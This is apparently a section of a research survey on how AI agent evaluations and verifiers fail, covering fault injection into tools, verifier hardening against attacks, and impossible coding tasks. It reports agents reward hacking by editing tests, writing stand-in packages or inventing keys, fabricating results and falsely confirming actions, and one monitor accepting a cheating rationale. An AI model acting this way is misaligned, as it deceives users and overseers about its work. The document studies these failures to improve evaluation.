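Language-model verifiers raise false alarms on clean runs, which can make them appear better at detecting planted errors than they are. *trajectory-judge* demonstrates this with a small model that saw only a customer's request and the agent's final reply. For four kinds of planted error, the model flagged between 34% and 76% of the damaged runs. But these errors did not affect the reply, so the model read the same text it would have read for the undamaged runs, and it flagged the undamaged runs just as often. When the same model received the full record and instructions to check every step, it flagged all 200 damaged runs and none of 100 clean ones.

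To correct for false alarms, each damaged run can be paired with a clean one. Subtracting the share of clean runs flagged from the share of damaged runs flagged gives Youden's index. Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, did this with 637 pairs of runs by a personal assistant, covering 13 kinds of fault. Their own verifier, Sauron, flagged 97% of the damaged runs and 2% of the clean ones, a difference of 0.95. A rival verifier, Gandalf, flagged 52% of the damaged runs and 43% of the clean ones, barely better than chance.

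By default, Gandalf inspects the final state of the environment but not the record of the agent's actions, and many of the faults were visible only in that record. Giving it the full record raised the difference to 0.67. It still failed on faults where the agent's action silently changed nothing, flagging clean runs slightly more often than damaged ones. Sauron detected all of these faults with no false alarms because it checks each claim against both the record and the stored data.

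The two verifiers were much closer on ordinary runs. Sanayei and colleagues had people judge 2,586 requirements in 100 episodes without planted faults. Sauron scored 0.96 and Gandalf 0.92 on F1, a measure that combines missed failures and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. The planted faults exposed a blind spot in Gandalf but exaggerated how much it mattered for this agent's usual mistakes. It might matter more if training taught an agent to make claims that Gandalf does not check.

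### Tools that announce writes that never occur

All of these audits assume that the environment's tools work. If a tool reports that it has sent a payment but sends none, a verifier that trusts the report will accept the run even if the agent did everything right. Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?*, looked for such discrepancies in 34 data-changing tools from four benchmarks. They turned each tool's documentation into an *executable contract*, a list of conditions that a program can check by comparing the environment's state before and after it calls the tool. They confirmed seven defective tools and one flawed grading method. They found most of these by reading the code, then used the program to confirm them.

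The clearest case is MedAgentBench, in which agents work with simulated medical records. When an agent submits a new record, such as a medication order, the benchmark replies that the request was "accepted and executed successfully", but no code in the benchmark writes the record. Its developers chose this simplification and described it in their paper, but the agent sees no mention of it.

The grader then uses that message as its evidence that the write occurred. Of the benchmark's 300 tasks, 150 involve a write, and the grader never looks for the new record in any of them. The developers reported success rates on these tasks from 0% to 71.33% for 12 models. Bellibatlu and colleagues conclude that the numbers measure whether the agent composed the right request. This is a useful skill, and the ranking of the models may well be right. But the score would be the same if every record had vanished,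 which is what happened. An agent careful enough to look up its new record would find nothing there, and might sensibly try again or report a failure. (Researchers also suppress writes on purpose, to test whether agents notice.)

A defective tool can also make a verifier reward the wrong behaviour. τ²-bench has a tool that adds mobile data to a customer's phone line. Its documentation requires the line to be active, but that check was disabled in the code. Bellibatlu and colleagues edited the reference solutions of all 1,120 tasks that use the tool to suspend the line before the data purchase and reactivate it afterwards. With the defective tool, the verifier gave every run full reward. When they restored the check, the purchase failed and the verifier rejected every run.

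None of the original reference solutions buys data for a suspended line, so this result shows what the verifier would do in an unusual situation, not how often published scores are wrong. After getting the repaired tool's error, a real agent might also reactivate the line and try again, which a fixed script cannot do.

Bellibatlu and colleagues examined all 25 data-changing tools in AgentDojo, a benchmark of agents' resistance to malicious instructions, and found that at least 5 did not behave as documented. For example, according to the documentation, a cancelled calendar event should no longer appear in the calendar, but searches still return it.

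The true number may be higher, because the checking program misses many defects. Bellibatlu and colleagues also tested the program by mutation, and it detected 11 of the 44 scorable defects they planted in real tools. In 29 of the 33 misses, the contract covered the defect but none of the test calls triggered it. They recommend that graders check for the change in the stored data and that benchmarks disclose every simplification where the agent can read it.

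### Repairing verifiers through repeated attacks

Abrich and Bellibatlu and colleagues wrote most of their tests by hand, which is impractical for thousands of tasks. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had language models find and repair the flaws. They first measured how common the flaws were in 1,860 tasks from five command-line benchmarks for agents. They told three leading models to pass each task's verifier without doing the task, and did not show them the verifier's code. Another language model confirmed successful attacks in 409 tasks (22%). In the widely used Terminal-Bench 2.0, it confirmed them in 47 of 89 tasks. People checked the first 49 environments with a confirmed attack and found no mistakes by the judging model.

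These models had instructions to cheat, so the figures show how many tasks an agent can exploit, not how often agents do so unprompted. They are also lower bounds, since another attacker might succeed where these three failed.

The repair starts by moving the verifier into a separate environment that receives only the files the task asks for, so the agent cannot tamper with it directly. Then a loop begins. An attacking model reads the verifier's code and tries to earn the reward dishonestly. If it succeeds, a second model proposes a repair, which has to pass three checks:

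- A reviewer confirms that the repair does not weaken the existing tests or change what the task requires.
- The repaired verifier must still accept every known honest solution.
- A fresh agent, with no access to the verifier or the solutions, must be able to solve the task honestly.

If the repair fails a check, the second model is told what went wrong and tries again. If the repair passes, the attacker attacks the repaired version. The loop runs for up to 15 rounds.

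Zeng and colleagues ran the loop with relatively weak models and then tested the results against stronger ones. They call this "weak-to-strong" hardening and hope it will let today's models prepare environments for more capable successors. The table gives the share of successful attempts by Claude Opus 5, one of the stronger models, on 102 Terminal-Bench tasks.

| Version of the verifier | Honest attempts | Attacks without the verifier's code | Attacks with the verifier's code |
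|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1% | 69.9% | 99.3% |
| Moved to a separate environment | 94.4% | 30.1% | 96.1% |
| After one round of repair | 93.8% | 24.5% | 83.3% |
| After the full loop | 91.2% | 12.1% | 63.1% |
| After the full loop, without the three checks | 71.2% | 7.5% | 57.5% |

Separating the verifier more than halved the success of attackers who could not read its code but hardly affected those who could. Repeated repair helped against both kinds of attacker. The single round of repair used up to 15 attacks collected in advance, but it could not address attacks that became relevant only after the first repair. In one task, the attacker found a new weakness after each fix, until the verifier checked the results independently and confirmed that every test had run.

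The remaining 63.1% is high. When Opus 5 could read the verifier's code, it still succeeded at least once in three attempts on 71.6% of the tasks. An agent in training normally cannot read that code, but it can learn from many thousands of rewards. In a toy example from *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, a search that saw only the rewards picked from a fixed set of answers to arithmetic problems. It found a wrongly accepted answer within two tries in 94 of 100 trials. A repaired verifier's resistance under long training may therefore lie somewhere between the two columns of attacks.

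Opus 5's honest success rate on Terminal-Bench fell by about 2 points from the original with the three checks and by about 22 without them, with most of the larger loss occurring by the second round. The unchecked repairs blocked a few more attacks, but any verifier that rejects more runs of every kind will do that.

Testing the repairs with a fresh agent revealed a problem that testing with known solutions had not. In a task to write an image classifier, one repair limited which files reached the verifier. All 11 known solutions still passed, but the fresh agent had organised its program differently and needed a file that the repair left out. The repairing model added the file to the list of allowed files and kept the new protection.

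Honest success rates fell more in SETA, a collection of automatically generated tasks, where Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate dropped from 92.5% to 84.5%. Zeng and colleagues counted an honest attempt as successful whenever the verifier accepted it, so part of this drop may come from the repaired verifier rejecting honest mistakes that the original had accepted. Separating these cases from rejected correct work would require an independent check of the solutions.

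The full loop cost about $1.45 in computing per task for Terminal-Bench, $1.65 for SETA and $4.42 for KernelBench, a benchmark of programs for graphics processors. These estimates leave out some of the calls to the judging and reviewing models.

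## Making tools fail while an agent is being evaluated

Abrich damaged runs that had already ended, so no agent could notice the damage and respond. Fault injection makes tools fail while the agent is still working. The shop's payment tool might return an error when the agent tries to refund order 1042, or it might confirm the refund without sending any money. Bellibatlu and colleagues found defects that make benchmark tools misreport in this way. Such a run tests whether the agent can recover and whether the verifier can distinguish a real recovery from an answer the agent made up.

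### Kinds of tool fault

Four properties of a fault determine what an honest agent can do about it.

| Property | Possibilities | Examples in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | A *loud fault* returns an error message. A *silent fault* returns a plausible but false result. | "Payment service unavailable"; a confirmation of a refund that never happened |
| Persistence | A transient fault clears if the agent tries again. A persistent fault does not. | A timeout; a revoked password |
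| Place | The fault affects reading, writing, or the format of the data (its schema). | A lookup omits half the orders; a refund goes unsaved; amounts switch from dollars to cents |
| Recovery | A legitimate route to the goal remains, or none does. | A second lookup tool works; every way of sending money is down |

How to score the run depends on whether the task can still be completed after the tool fails. If it can, the fault is a neutral change, and a capable agent should still finish the task. If it can't, the fault is a breaking change. The agent can then at best report the problem, and any verdict that it completed the task is a false positive.

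When a fault is silent, the agent also needs a way to discover that the result is false. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) describes a test server on which every fault returns a well-formed answer with the standard HTTP success code. One fault drops the last filter from a search, so a search for red shoes under $50 would return red shoes at any price, which an agent could notice by checking the prices. Another fault gives the same false answer everywhere, so an agent could not detect it by comparing the server's answers with one another, and it would be unfair to blame the agent for accepting the false answer.

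Agents handle loud faults much better than silent ones. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) tested six models in 1,920 trials. The agents recognised that something was wrong in 91.3% of trials when a tool returned an error message, but in only 58.8% when it returned a wrong value in the proper format. They also reported nonexistent problems 26.8% of the time. After subtracting these false alarms, the detection rate for silent faults was about half that for loud ones (32.0 points against 64.5). Prompting the agents to check after each call did not close the gap. *AgentCheck* (2026) found a similar pattern in five agent configurations, which passed an average of 8.6 to 10 tests out of 10 when a tool failed to run properly, but only 4.2 to 5.2 when it returned bad data.

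### Putting an injector between the agent and its tools

An injector is a program that intercepts the traffic between an agent and its tools. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) describes one for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting language models to tools. Each time the agent calls a tool, the injector goes through four steps:

1. It reads the tool's name, the arguments and the context.
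2. It decides whether to cause a fault, and which one, using a fixed random seed so that the experimenter can repeat the schedule.
3. It forwards the call and alters the real tool's response, or it delays or withholds the response.
4. It records what it did.

The injector requires no changes to the agent or the tools. In one setting it passes every call through unchanged, which shows whether its presence alone affects the results.

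The experimenter has to choose where and when each fault should occur. In *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026), a configuration specifies a boundary (such as the one between the agent and a tool), a condition (such as the third call) and a type of fault. The study tests whether other programs can diagnose faults from the record of a run, so its injector writes each fault to a separate file that those programs do not receive.

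Evaluators should log whether each planned fault took effect, because many do not, and an agent that passes such a run has not shown that it can handle the fault. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, ran 2,100 tests with a planned fault, and in 118 of them the agent never made the call that would have triggered it. One type of fault, which returned only part of a tool's result, fired in 307 runs but changed nothing in 84 of them, for example because the result had only one row.

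The log should also keep the original and altered versions of every message. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026), the injector changed one argument in the agent's first tool call, such as replacing London with Manchester. The log kept both what the agent wrote and what the tool received, so Gurram could separate the agent's own mistakes from the planted one. When the injector suppresses a write, the log should also include the stored record after the call, because the tool's reply is deliberately false.

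### Three benchmarks and how they define success

ReliabilityBench, by Gupta, tests agents on 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. For a flight booking, its verifier checks that the final state contains a confirmed reservation in the right passenger's name. An agent that retries after a timeout gets full credit, and so does one that never detects a fault that didn't affect the result.

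The study covers 1,280 episodes with two models from 2024, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Agents built on ReAct, a simple loop of reasoning and acting, recovered from 38 of the 47 errors they encountered. Agents built on Reflexion, which adds a step for reviewing mistakes, recovered from 35 of 52. These counts include only explicit errors, not silent faults.

Gupta also tested some fault types separately. Agents passed 98.75% of episodes when timeouts were the only fault type, 97.5% with only partial responses and 93.75% with only rate limits (refusals because the agent has made too many requests). Gupta concludes that rate limits do the most damage, but each type had only 80 episodes, so the figures correspond to 79, 78 and 75 successes and the ranking depends on a few runs. Many episodes may also have had no fault. If each call has a 17.5% chance of failing, as in the benchmark's medium setting,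 an episode with four calls has no fault 46% of the time.

Tian, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Function Calling*, made recovery a requirement of their benchmark, ToolBench-X. It has 1,106 tasks and five kinds of fault:

- *Specification drift*: the tool no longer matches its documentation.
- *Invocation error*: the tool receives incomplete or altered arguments.
- *Execution failure*: the tool crashes or times out.
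- *Output drift*: the tool returns the right result in an unexpected format.
- *Cross-source conflict*: several sources are incomplete or disagree.

A program checked that the expected recovery route led to the right answer in each task, and people reviewed the tasks. A run succeeds if the final state the benchmark records matches the right answer, or if the agent's last message contains that answer. An agent that reports a broken tool and stops therefore fails, which is reasonable when a solution always exists. The message check is somewhat lenient, since a message that lists several candidate answers could pass.

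The best of 12 models, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite, solved 51.3% of the tasks, and GPT-5.4 solved 45.3%. On average, the models solved 58.1% of tasks with output drift but 26.0% of those with invocation errors. Tian and colleagues chose a fault to suit each task, so some of this difference may come from differences between the tasks.

Tian and colleagues tested five models on a subset of 200 tasks under several conditions to find out why agents failed. Without faults, the models scored roughly 35 to 50 points higher. When a model failed a task with a fault, a short hint about what was wrong with the tools raised accuracy by 25.5 to 35.5 points. Ten extra rounds of interaction without a hint raised it by only 3.5 to 11.5 points. GPT-5.4-Mini, for example, reached 84.0% with hints and 52.0% with extra rounds. Tian and colleagues conclude that agents mostly fail to diagnose the problem, and the comparison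 supports this conclusion. However, both kinds of help began only after the agent had failed, and in a real shop nobody would tell the agent that it had failed.

AgentChaos, a 2026 paper by Tan, Sun and colleagues for the Automated Software Engineering conference (ASE), alters the responses that an agent receives from the company hosting its language model and leaves the tools alone. The researchers tried 65 fault configurations on five agent systems with four models. Pass@1, the share of tasks solved on the first attempt, fell by as much as 50 percentage points. Truncated and empty responses did more damage than the most severe faults because they spread through the system without raising an error. Truncation was also the hardest fault to diagnose, with an accuracy of 4.3%.

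A plain pass rate doesn't reward an agent for honestly reporting a broken tool. The agent scores zero, the same as one that makes up an answer the verifier rejects. If the verifier accepts one made-up answer in ten, an agent that cannot do the task earns an average reward of 0.1 by making up answers and 0 by reporting the failure.

### Made-up results

Kaynar and colleagues score fabricated answers separately from honest failures. They gave four models 30 tasks with real files, databases and a local web server, and another model compared each final answer with the known right answer. An answer counts as *fabricated* if it asserts a wrong or unsupported value, and as an *honest failure* if it reports that the data is unavailable or gives no result. The table covers some of the nine fault types.

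| Fault | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial result | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Malformed output | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| Timeout | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% |
| Login required | 33.3% | 13.2% | 53.4% |
| Permission denied | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |
| All nine types | 45.6% | 17.3% | 37.1% |

Partial results caused the most fabrication. In one run, a tool returned half the rows of a sales table, and the agent reported total revenue of $32,000 when the true figure was $48,750. The 38.3% fabrication rate includes runs in which the fault changed nothing, so the rate is probably higher among runs where data was missing.

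The models also fabricated at different rates, DeepSeek-V4 in 5.5% of its runs and Llama-3.1-8B in 25.9%. Claude Haiku 4.5 was correct almost as often as DeepSeek-V4 (62.9% versus 67.6%) but fabricated more than three times as often.

"Fabricated" covers two different mistakes here. An agent may add up the rows it received, unaware that half are missing, or it may state a figure after the computer has refused it access to the file. Only the second involves making something up, so the 15.3% for denied permission is better evidence of invention than the 38.3% for partial results.

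Kaynar and colleagues also varied the content of the faulty response while keeping the tool and the moment of failure the same. Agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs when the response contained partial data, 19.8% when it was empty and 16.0% when it was an explicit refusal. The agents seldom questioned what they received. In 554 of 609 runs with partial or malformed data, they repeated the faulty call at most once, a pattern Kaynar and colleagues call "silent ingestion". Agents repeated the call more than once in too few runs to show whether doing so helps.

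Telling the agents never to make up a value reduced fabrication from 17.3% to 13.7% overall, but did not reduce it when tools returned partial results. An agent that does not know its data is incomplete has no reason to think the instruction applies. Removing the agents' written reasoning raised fabrication to 25.6% and left the share of correct answers unchanged.

Kaynar and colleagues then added a monitor, a second and stronger model that supervises the agent once an error has appeared. Their first version also asked this model whether the final answer was made up. Of its 118 vetoes, 46 blocked wrong answers and 39 blocked correct ones. The improved version is "verification-first", which means that it checks as much as possible with ordinary code:

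1. If the answer contains a total, average or count, the code recalculates it from the rows the agent retrieved.
2. For other answers, the code looks for the main values in the tools' outputs and objects if none of them appears.
3. If the answer contains no value to check, the monitor asks the agent to restate its result.
4. The stronger model then judges only whether the agent has answered a different question.

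When the code flags an answer, the agent can revise it once. With the monitor, correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3% and fabrication fell from 17.3% to 10.8%. The monitor helped much less with partial results, where fabrication fell from 38.3% to 32.1%. A total calculated from incomplete rows agrees with those rows, so the code finds no mismatch. Partial results also come without an error message, so the monitor never acted in 224 of the 324 runs with partial results.

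### Verifiers that accept them

Verifiers also have trouble with made-up results. Kaynar and colleagues had two language models sort 216 runs into categories of behaviour, such as drifting from the goal or retrying in a loop. They agreed on 67% of runs, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance, with a maximum of 1) of 0.58. When the models instead compared each final answer with the right one and chose among the three outcomes, they agreed on 94%, with a kappa of 0.91.

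Agreement between labellers doesn't guarantee accuracy, however. In Gurram's study, three people labelled 100 runs from a benchmark with simulated tools and agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.88. But the reference answers they worked from only described the task, as in "Weather analysis for Mumbai", and did not include the correct temperature. Gurram compared their labels with a strict verifier that recomputes what the tools should have returned, then checks the agent's calls, the resulting state and the values in the answer. The people and the verifier disagreed on 18 runs. The simulator's records supported the verifier in 16 of these and the people in none, with two unclear. In eight of the 18, the agent had described a plausible result without using any tool.

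A lenient program, which accepted an answer if it contained a few words or characters from the reference, did even worse. It gave Gemini 2.0 Flash 63.4% on 306 runs, while the strict verifier gave the same runs 5.6%. The model used no tool in 94% of these runs. It tended to write a tool call and a final answer together, and the software running it ended the episode before executing the call. Gurram therefore attributes these rates to the model and the software jointly.

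The choice of verifier also changes how harmful a planted fault appears. Gurram compared 1,085 pairs of runs, where one run in each pair had a single wrong argument in its first tool call.

| Verifier | Increase in error rate |
|---|---|
| Strict verifier | 22.0 points |
| Majority of three language-model judges | 2.5 points |
| Matching words from the reference | −3.2 points |

Asking a tool about the wrong city slightly improved the agents' answers by the word-matching measure. Even with the strict verifier, a small increase in error rate does not always mean that an agent is robust. Gemini 2.0 Flash's error rate rose by only 0.6 points because it made so few tool calls that there was seldom anything to corrupt.

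### How the error message reaches the agent

The same error can lead an agent to retry, give up or invent a result, depending on where in the conversation it appears. Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026), in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, tested this with 13 open models of 3 to 70 billion parameters. Each error had a clear right response. The agent should repeat the call after a dropped connection, correct it after an invalid argument, and stop and tell the user when it is denied access.

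When the error appeared only in the tool's reply, as usual, five of the first six models retried a call after a temporary failure in at most 37% of cases. Woo and colleagues then had the software that runs the model insert a note in a user message, restating the error and explaining what to do next. This helped most models, but the effect depended on the layout of the conversation. With the ordinary layout, Llama-3.3-70B correctly stopped after a permanent error in 95% of cases. It stopped in only 2% when the software deleted the failed call and added the note to the user's earlier message, but in 100% when the software kept the failed call and put the same note in a new user message.

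The layout also affected fabrication in a small test with a coding agent, which had to fetch data from a service and write it to a result file. When the service refused access, the agent still wrote a file in 5 of 12 runs, and had to make up the contents. With the note in a new message, it reported the problem in all 12 runs and wrote no file. Because the note contained instructions on what to do, the test measures how well the agent follows advice rather than how well it diagnoses a fault unaided.

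On ToolMaze, a benchmark with injected tool errors, the note raised the pass rate for loud faults by 14.2 points in smaller models and 10.5 points in larger ones. When a task has a permanent fault, a "pass" means only that the model stopped, not that it completed the task. Woo and colleagues also warn against advising an agent to repeat an action such as a payment, because a payment that seems to have failed may have gone through.

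An agent's score when its tools fail therefore reflects both the model and the software around it. Two laboratories could test the same model with the same tool fault and get different results because their software presents errors differently.

### What the agent had seen before it relied on a false result

Researchers often measure the effect of a silent fault by the *adoption rate*, the share of runs in which the agent treats the false result as true. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026), agents adopted 68.0% of corrupted search results in one condition. That alone does not show that they trust tools too much, because a search tool is meant to supply what the model doesn't know. A stricter measure includes only questions the model can answer without the tool. Models that got 85.2–93.6% of questions right unaided still adopted the corrupted result on 49.1–60.2% of those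 questions.

An agent can also find evidence during the run that contradicts a tool's result. *SSCBench* (He, Dong et al., 2026) studies when that evidence appears. In its main example, a customer asks an airline's agent to change a reservation. The injector suppresses the change, but the tool still returns "success". One agent tells the customer that the flight has changed and only then looks up the reservation, which is unchanged. Another looks it up first and still makes the same false claim. Both agents accept the false result, but only the second had evidence against it when it made the claim.

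He and colleagues define four moments in a run:

- *Fault delivery* (*T*_F) is when the agent receives the false result.
- *Arrival of counterevidence* (*T*_E) is the first step at which everything the agent has seen is enough to contradict that result. If this never happens, *T*_E = ∞.
- *First use* (*T*_S) is the agent's first message or action after the fault that depends on the affected fact, whether it gets the fact right or wrong.
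- *First faulty reliance* (*T*_U) is the first use that treats the false result as true.

Evidence arrives in time if *T*_E < *T*_S, late if *T*_S < *T*_E < ∞, and never if *T*_E = ∞. Evidence counts only if it comes from a source at least as authoritative as the false result, concerns the same record and request, is free of the injector's changes, and is sufficient given what the agent can see. Looking up the reservation after the suppressed change meets these conditions, unless a later change has altered the reservation.

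He et al. include a case in the benchmark only if the evidence arrives before first use in at least one legitimate sequence of actions (*T*_E < *T*_S < ∞), and they record such a sequence for every case. They built 120 cases from the airline and retail tasks of τ-bench, 30 for each of four faults, and ran them with five models. A model attempted a case only if it had first solved the task without the fault. This produced 1,191 faulted runs, and the fault took effect in 1,189 of them. The main results use one run per model and case.

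| Fault | Where the contrary evidence is | Runs | Adopted the false result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return flight moved to an earlier date | In the same response, which also gives the outbound flight | 149 | 149 |
| Type of payment changed | In the same response, which also gives the payment's ID | 150 | 89 |
| Wrong option listed for an ordered item | In the product's record, once the agent has matched it to the item | 58 | 47 |
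| Booking change suppressed behind "success" | In the reservation, if the agent looks it up again | 141 | 101 |

In the suppressed-change test, 101 of 141 runs (72%) adopted the false result. Of those 101, only 17 had seen contrary evidence before first using the result, 27 saw it afterwards, and 57 never saw it. He and colleagues also report how often each model obtained the evidence in time, and those figures add up to the total number of runs in each group.

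| When the agent saw the unchanged reservation | Runs | Adopted the false result |
|---|---|---|
| Before first use | 57 | 17 (30%) |
| After first use | 27 | 27 (100%) |
| Never | 57 | 57 (100%) |

Most of the agents that adopted the false result had not checked the reservation. GPT-5.6-luna saw the unchanged reservation before first use in all 29 of its runs and adopted the false result once. DeepSeek-V4-Pro never saw it in 30 runs and adopted the false result every time. This comparison does not prove that checking prevented the error, because the models that check may also be more careful in other ways.

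An experiment with the interface gives stronger evidence. He and colleagues removed a cue that encouraged agents to reread the reservation, then repeated 115 of the runs.

| | With the cue | Without the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Read the reservation again | 61 of 115 | 18 of 115 |
| Saw the evidence before first use | 54 of 115 | 0 of 115 |
| Adopted the false result | 76 of 115 | 115 of 115 |

Adoption rose from 66% to 100% with the same models and faults. A model's apparent checking habits can depend heavily on a detail of the interface. He and colleagues caution that removing the cue might have affected behaviour in other ways, so the experiment does not prove that the missing evidence caused the whole increase.

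In another check, they altered the stored record to match the false message, so the agent had no discrepancy to find. The agent then adopted the suppressed booking change in all 56 runs, up from 47, so the true record had made a difference in only nine.

### Which claims an adoption rate supports

The 72% adoption rate in the suppressed-change test is evidence that these agents usually repeated a false confirmation or acted on it. Only the 57 runs with timely contrary evidence can show how often agents ignored such evidence, and they did so in 17 of them (30%). The results by model imply that at least 13 of those 17 cases came from a single model, deepseek-flash, so the 30% rate is weak evidence about agents in general.

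The altered flight dates are better evidence that agents overlook contradictions. In all 149 runs, the tool's response showed a return flight that left before the outbound one, in time for the agent to catch the error, but the agent still adopted the false date. Noticing the problem required comparing two dates, so the result may reflect inattention more than misplaced trust in the tool.

Measuring adoption requires someone to read each run and decide whether the agent relied on the false result, and automatic judges do this poorly. He and colleagues tested several of them on 120 faulted runs that people had labelled. One language-model judge, which had a description of the fault, wrongly reported adoption in 5 of 32 clean runs. It made the same mistake in 16 of 20 faulted runs in which the agent had not adopted the false result. It seems to have detected the fault and counted it as adoption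 by the agent. Clean runs are therefore a poor control for such a judge, and runs in which the agent handled the fault well are a better one.

Final success can also hide an earlier error. Of the 27 agents that saw the unchanged reservation too late, 26 had stopped endorsing the false result by the end of the run. But 14 of the 17 that saw it in time and relied on the false result anyway were still endorsing it at the end. He and colleagues therefore distinguish between preventing an error, revising a false belief later, and repairing any damage. Their data cover the first two. Showing that an agent repaired the damage would require inspecting the stored records.

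Suppose the shop's payment tool falsely confirms the refund for order 1042. The agent tells the customer the money is on its way, later looks up the order, finds no refund and sends it again. The customer ends up with the right amount, so a verifier that reads the final database returns 1, as it would for an agent that checked the order before telling the customer anything.

Final states can vary too much between runs to show a fault's effect. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, the final states of two fault-free runs agreed only 63.3% of the time. Of the faults tested, only a missing tool clearly lowered agreement, to 39.9%, even though agents often failed to notice silent faults. To detect false claims an agent made during a run, a verifier has to compare each message with the state of the database when the agent sent it.

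## Impossible tasks, missing parts and planted shortcuts in coding environments

When a tool fails, someone usually has to read the transcript to tell whether the agent was misled or made something up. Experiments in coding environments are easier to score because the experimenter controls both the tests a program must pass and the files the agent can find.

Suppose the shop asks a coding agent to write the function that calculates refunds, and the instructions specify a $40 refund for a returned $40 item. The experimenter can alter a test so that it passes only if the refund is $41, which makes the honest solution fail. Or the experimenter can withhold something the agent needs, such as the payment company's software library. The experimenter can also leave the task solvable by honest work but add a shortcut, such as a folder containing the finished function, and use a program to record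 whether the agent opens it.

If the test requires $41, every pass is a false positive, because no function can both follow the instructions and satisfy the test. Such a pass is direct evidence against the reward, whatever the agent's motives. The same is true when the library is missing, provided the agent cannot get it. A planted shortcut gives weaker evidence about the reward, because an agent that opens the folder may also be able to write the function itself.

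### Tests that contradict the instructions

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) made impossible versions of tasks from LiveCodeBench (a set of short programming problems) and SWE-bench Verified by having a language model alter the tests in one of two ways. A "one-off" change replaces one expected result with a wrong one. A "conflicting" change keeps the original test and adds a copy that expects a different result, so the two tests contradict each other.

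The model sometimes failed to make a task impossible. For SWE-bench, Zhong and colleagues ran the original fix and an empty submission against every altered task, and discarded the task if either passed. This removed 8.8% of the one-off changes and 3.4% of the conflicting ones. They could not check the LiveCodeBench tasks this way because LiveCodeBench has no standard solutions.

The agents could read and edit the tests and received feedback after each failed submission. They were instructed not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain if a test was wrong. GPT-5 still passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks, but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks.

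The wording of the instructions made a large difference on short problems. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5 passed 92% under loose instructions and 1% under strict ones. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, the rate fell only from 66% to 54%. Letting agents hand a flawed task to a person, which ended the run immediately, helped more. GPT-5's rate dropped from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Claude Opus 4.1's fell much less.

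Hiding the tests reduced cheating to almost nothing, but agents also solved fewer of the original tasks. Making the tests read-only restored performance on the original tasks and stopped Claude models from editing the tests, their most common cheating method. Agents could still cheat in other ways, such as writing code that recognises a particular test and handles it as a special case.

These pass rates measure how often an agent violates its instructions to pass a test. They don't measure how often ordinary tests accept bad work, because the altered tests are designed to reject every correct solution. Cheating takes skill as well as willingness, so a weak model can get a good score just by failing the tests. This may be why models cheated more on tasks whose original versions were easier.

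Judging the same behaviour from transcripts is harder. Language models acting as monitors caught 86–89% of the cheating on LiveCodeBench but only 42–65% on SWE-bench. In one case, the task was to stop a program from relying on outdated setting names, but the altered test required the old names to take priority. Claude Opus 4.1 complied with the test, citing backward compatibility, and the monitor accepted the explanation.

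Newer models do no better. Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, ran GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 on 100 impossible tasks each, and each model passed between 78% and 100% of them. These results don't establish a trend, because changing the instructions alone moved GPT-5's pass rate between 92% and 1%.

Benchmarks also contain impossible tasks by accident. For *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) reviewed the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified. They repaired or discarded 141 of them, mainly because the hidden tests required something the instructions never mentioned. In one task, agents reported an application's name as "Sample.app", as the instructions implied, but the test required "Sample". No agent tried on the original version passed, while all five systems tried on the corrected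 version did. A pass on the original version would have been suspicious, because an agent that meets an unstated requirement may have seen the official fix.

### Dependencies that an agent cannot obtain

Most software needs packages written by other people, called dependencies. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (Matter, 2026), a student project at Uppsala University, tested agents whose job is to install a project's dependencies and get its tests running. Matter built four small projects that each required an invented package the agent had no legitimate way to obtain. For example, one package was supposedly on a company server that the agent could not reach. The tests could pass only if the agent wrote a stand-in for the package or changed the tests.

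Two existing systems, Repo2Run and SetupX, created stand-ins in almost every early run and mostly reported success. Repo2Run's own check confirms only that the tests can be found and loaded, not that they pass.

Removing a part does not always make a task impossible. When Matter deleted components from three real projects, SetupX legitimately recovered all of them from public sources. In a fourth project, Matter added a security check that depended on a secret key. SetupX searched for the key, tried to guess it, then invented one and changed the test to match.

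SetupX fabricated the package in all 16 runs without a rule against stand-ins and in 15 of 24 runs with one. In one run, the agent quoted the rule and wrote that it should report a failure, but then decided that it was merely "providing the missing dependency" and built the package.

Matter next wrote a simpler agent to compare remedies. The table shows how many runs out of 16 passed the tests, which the agent could do only by cheating.

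| Remedy | Qwen3.5-Plus | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 16 |
| A tool for reporting problems | 16 | 16 |
| A general policy against reward hacking | 16 | 16 |
| Policy and reporting tool | 16 | 5 |
| Policy and reporting tool, plus a rule against stand-ins | 2 | 0 |
| Direct instruction to stop and not write stand-ins | 3 | 0 |
| Direct instruction, plus a reporting tool that ends the run | 0 | 0 |

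The general policy and the reporting tool came from experiments by Francesca Gomez, where together they cut reward hacking from 23.6% to 5.3% across eight models. Here they had no effect on Qwen until the policy named the forbidden behaviour. Even when Qwen avoided the stand-in, it did not always report the problem. Under the direct instruction alone, its other 13 runs continued until the 60-step limit.

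The best remedy did not transfer easily to the older systems. In Repo2Run, agents still cheated in 13 of 16 runs after Matter added the instruction and a proper reporting tool. They cheated in none of the runs after Matter also replaced Repo2Run's prompt and removed a reminder, repeated at every step, to make the tests pass.

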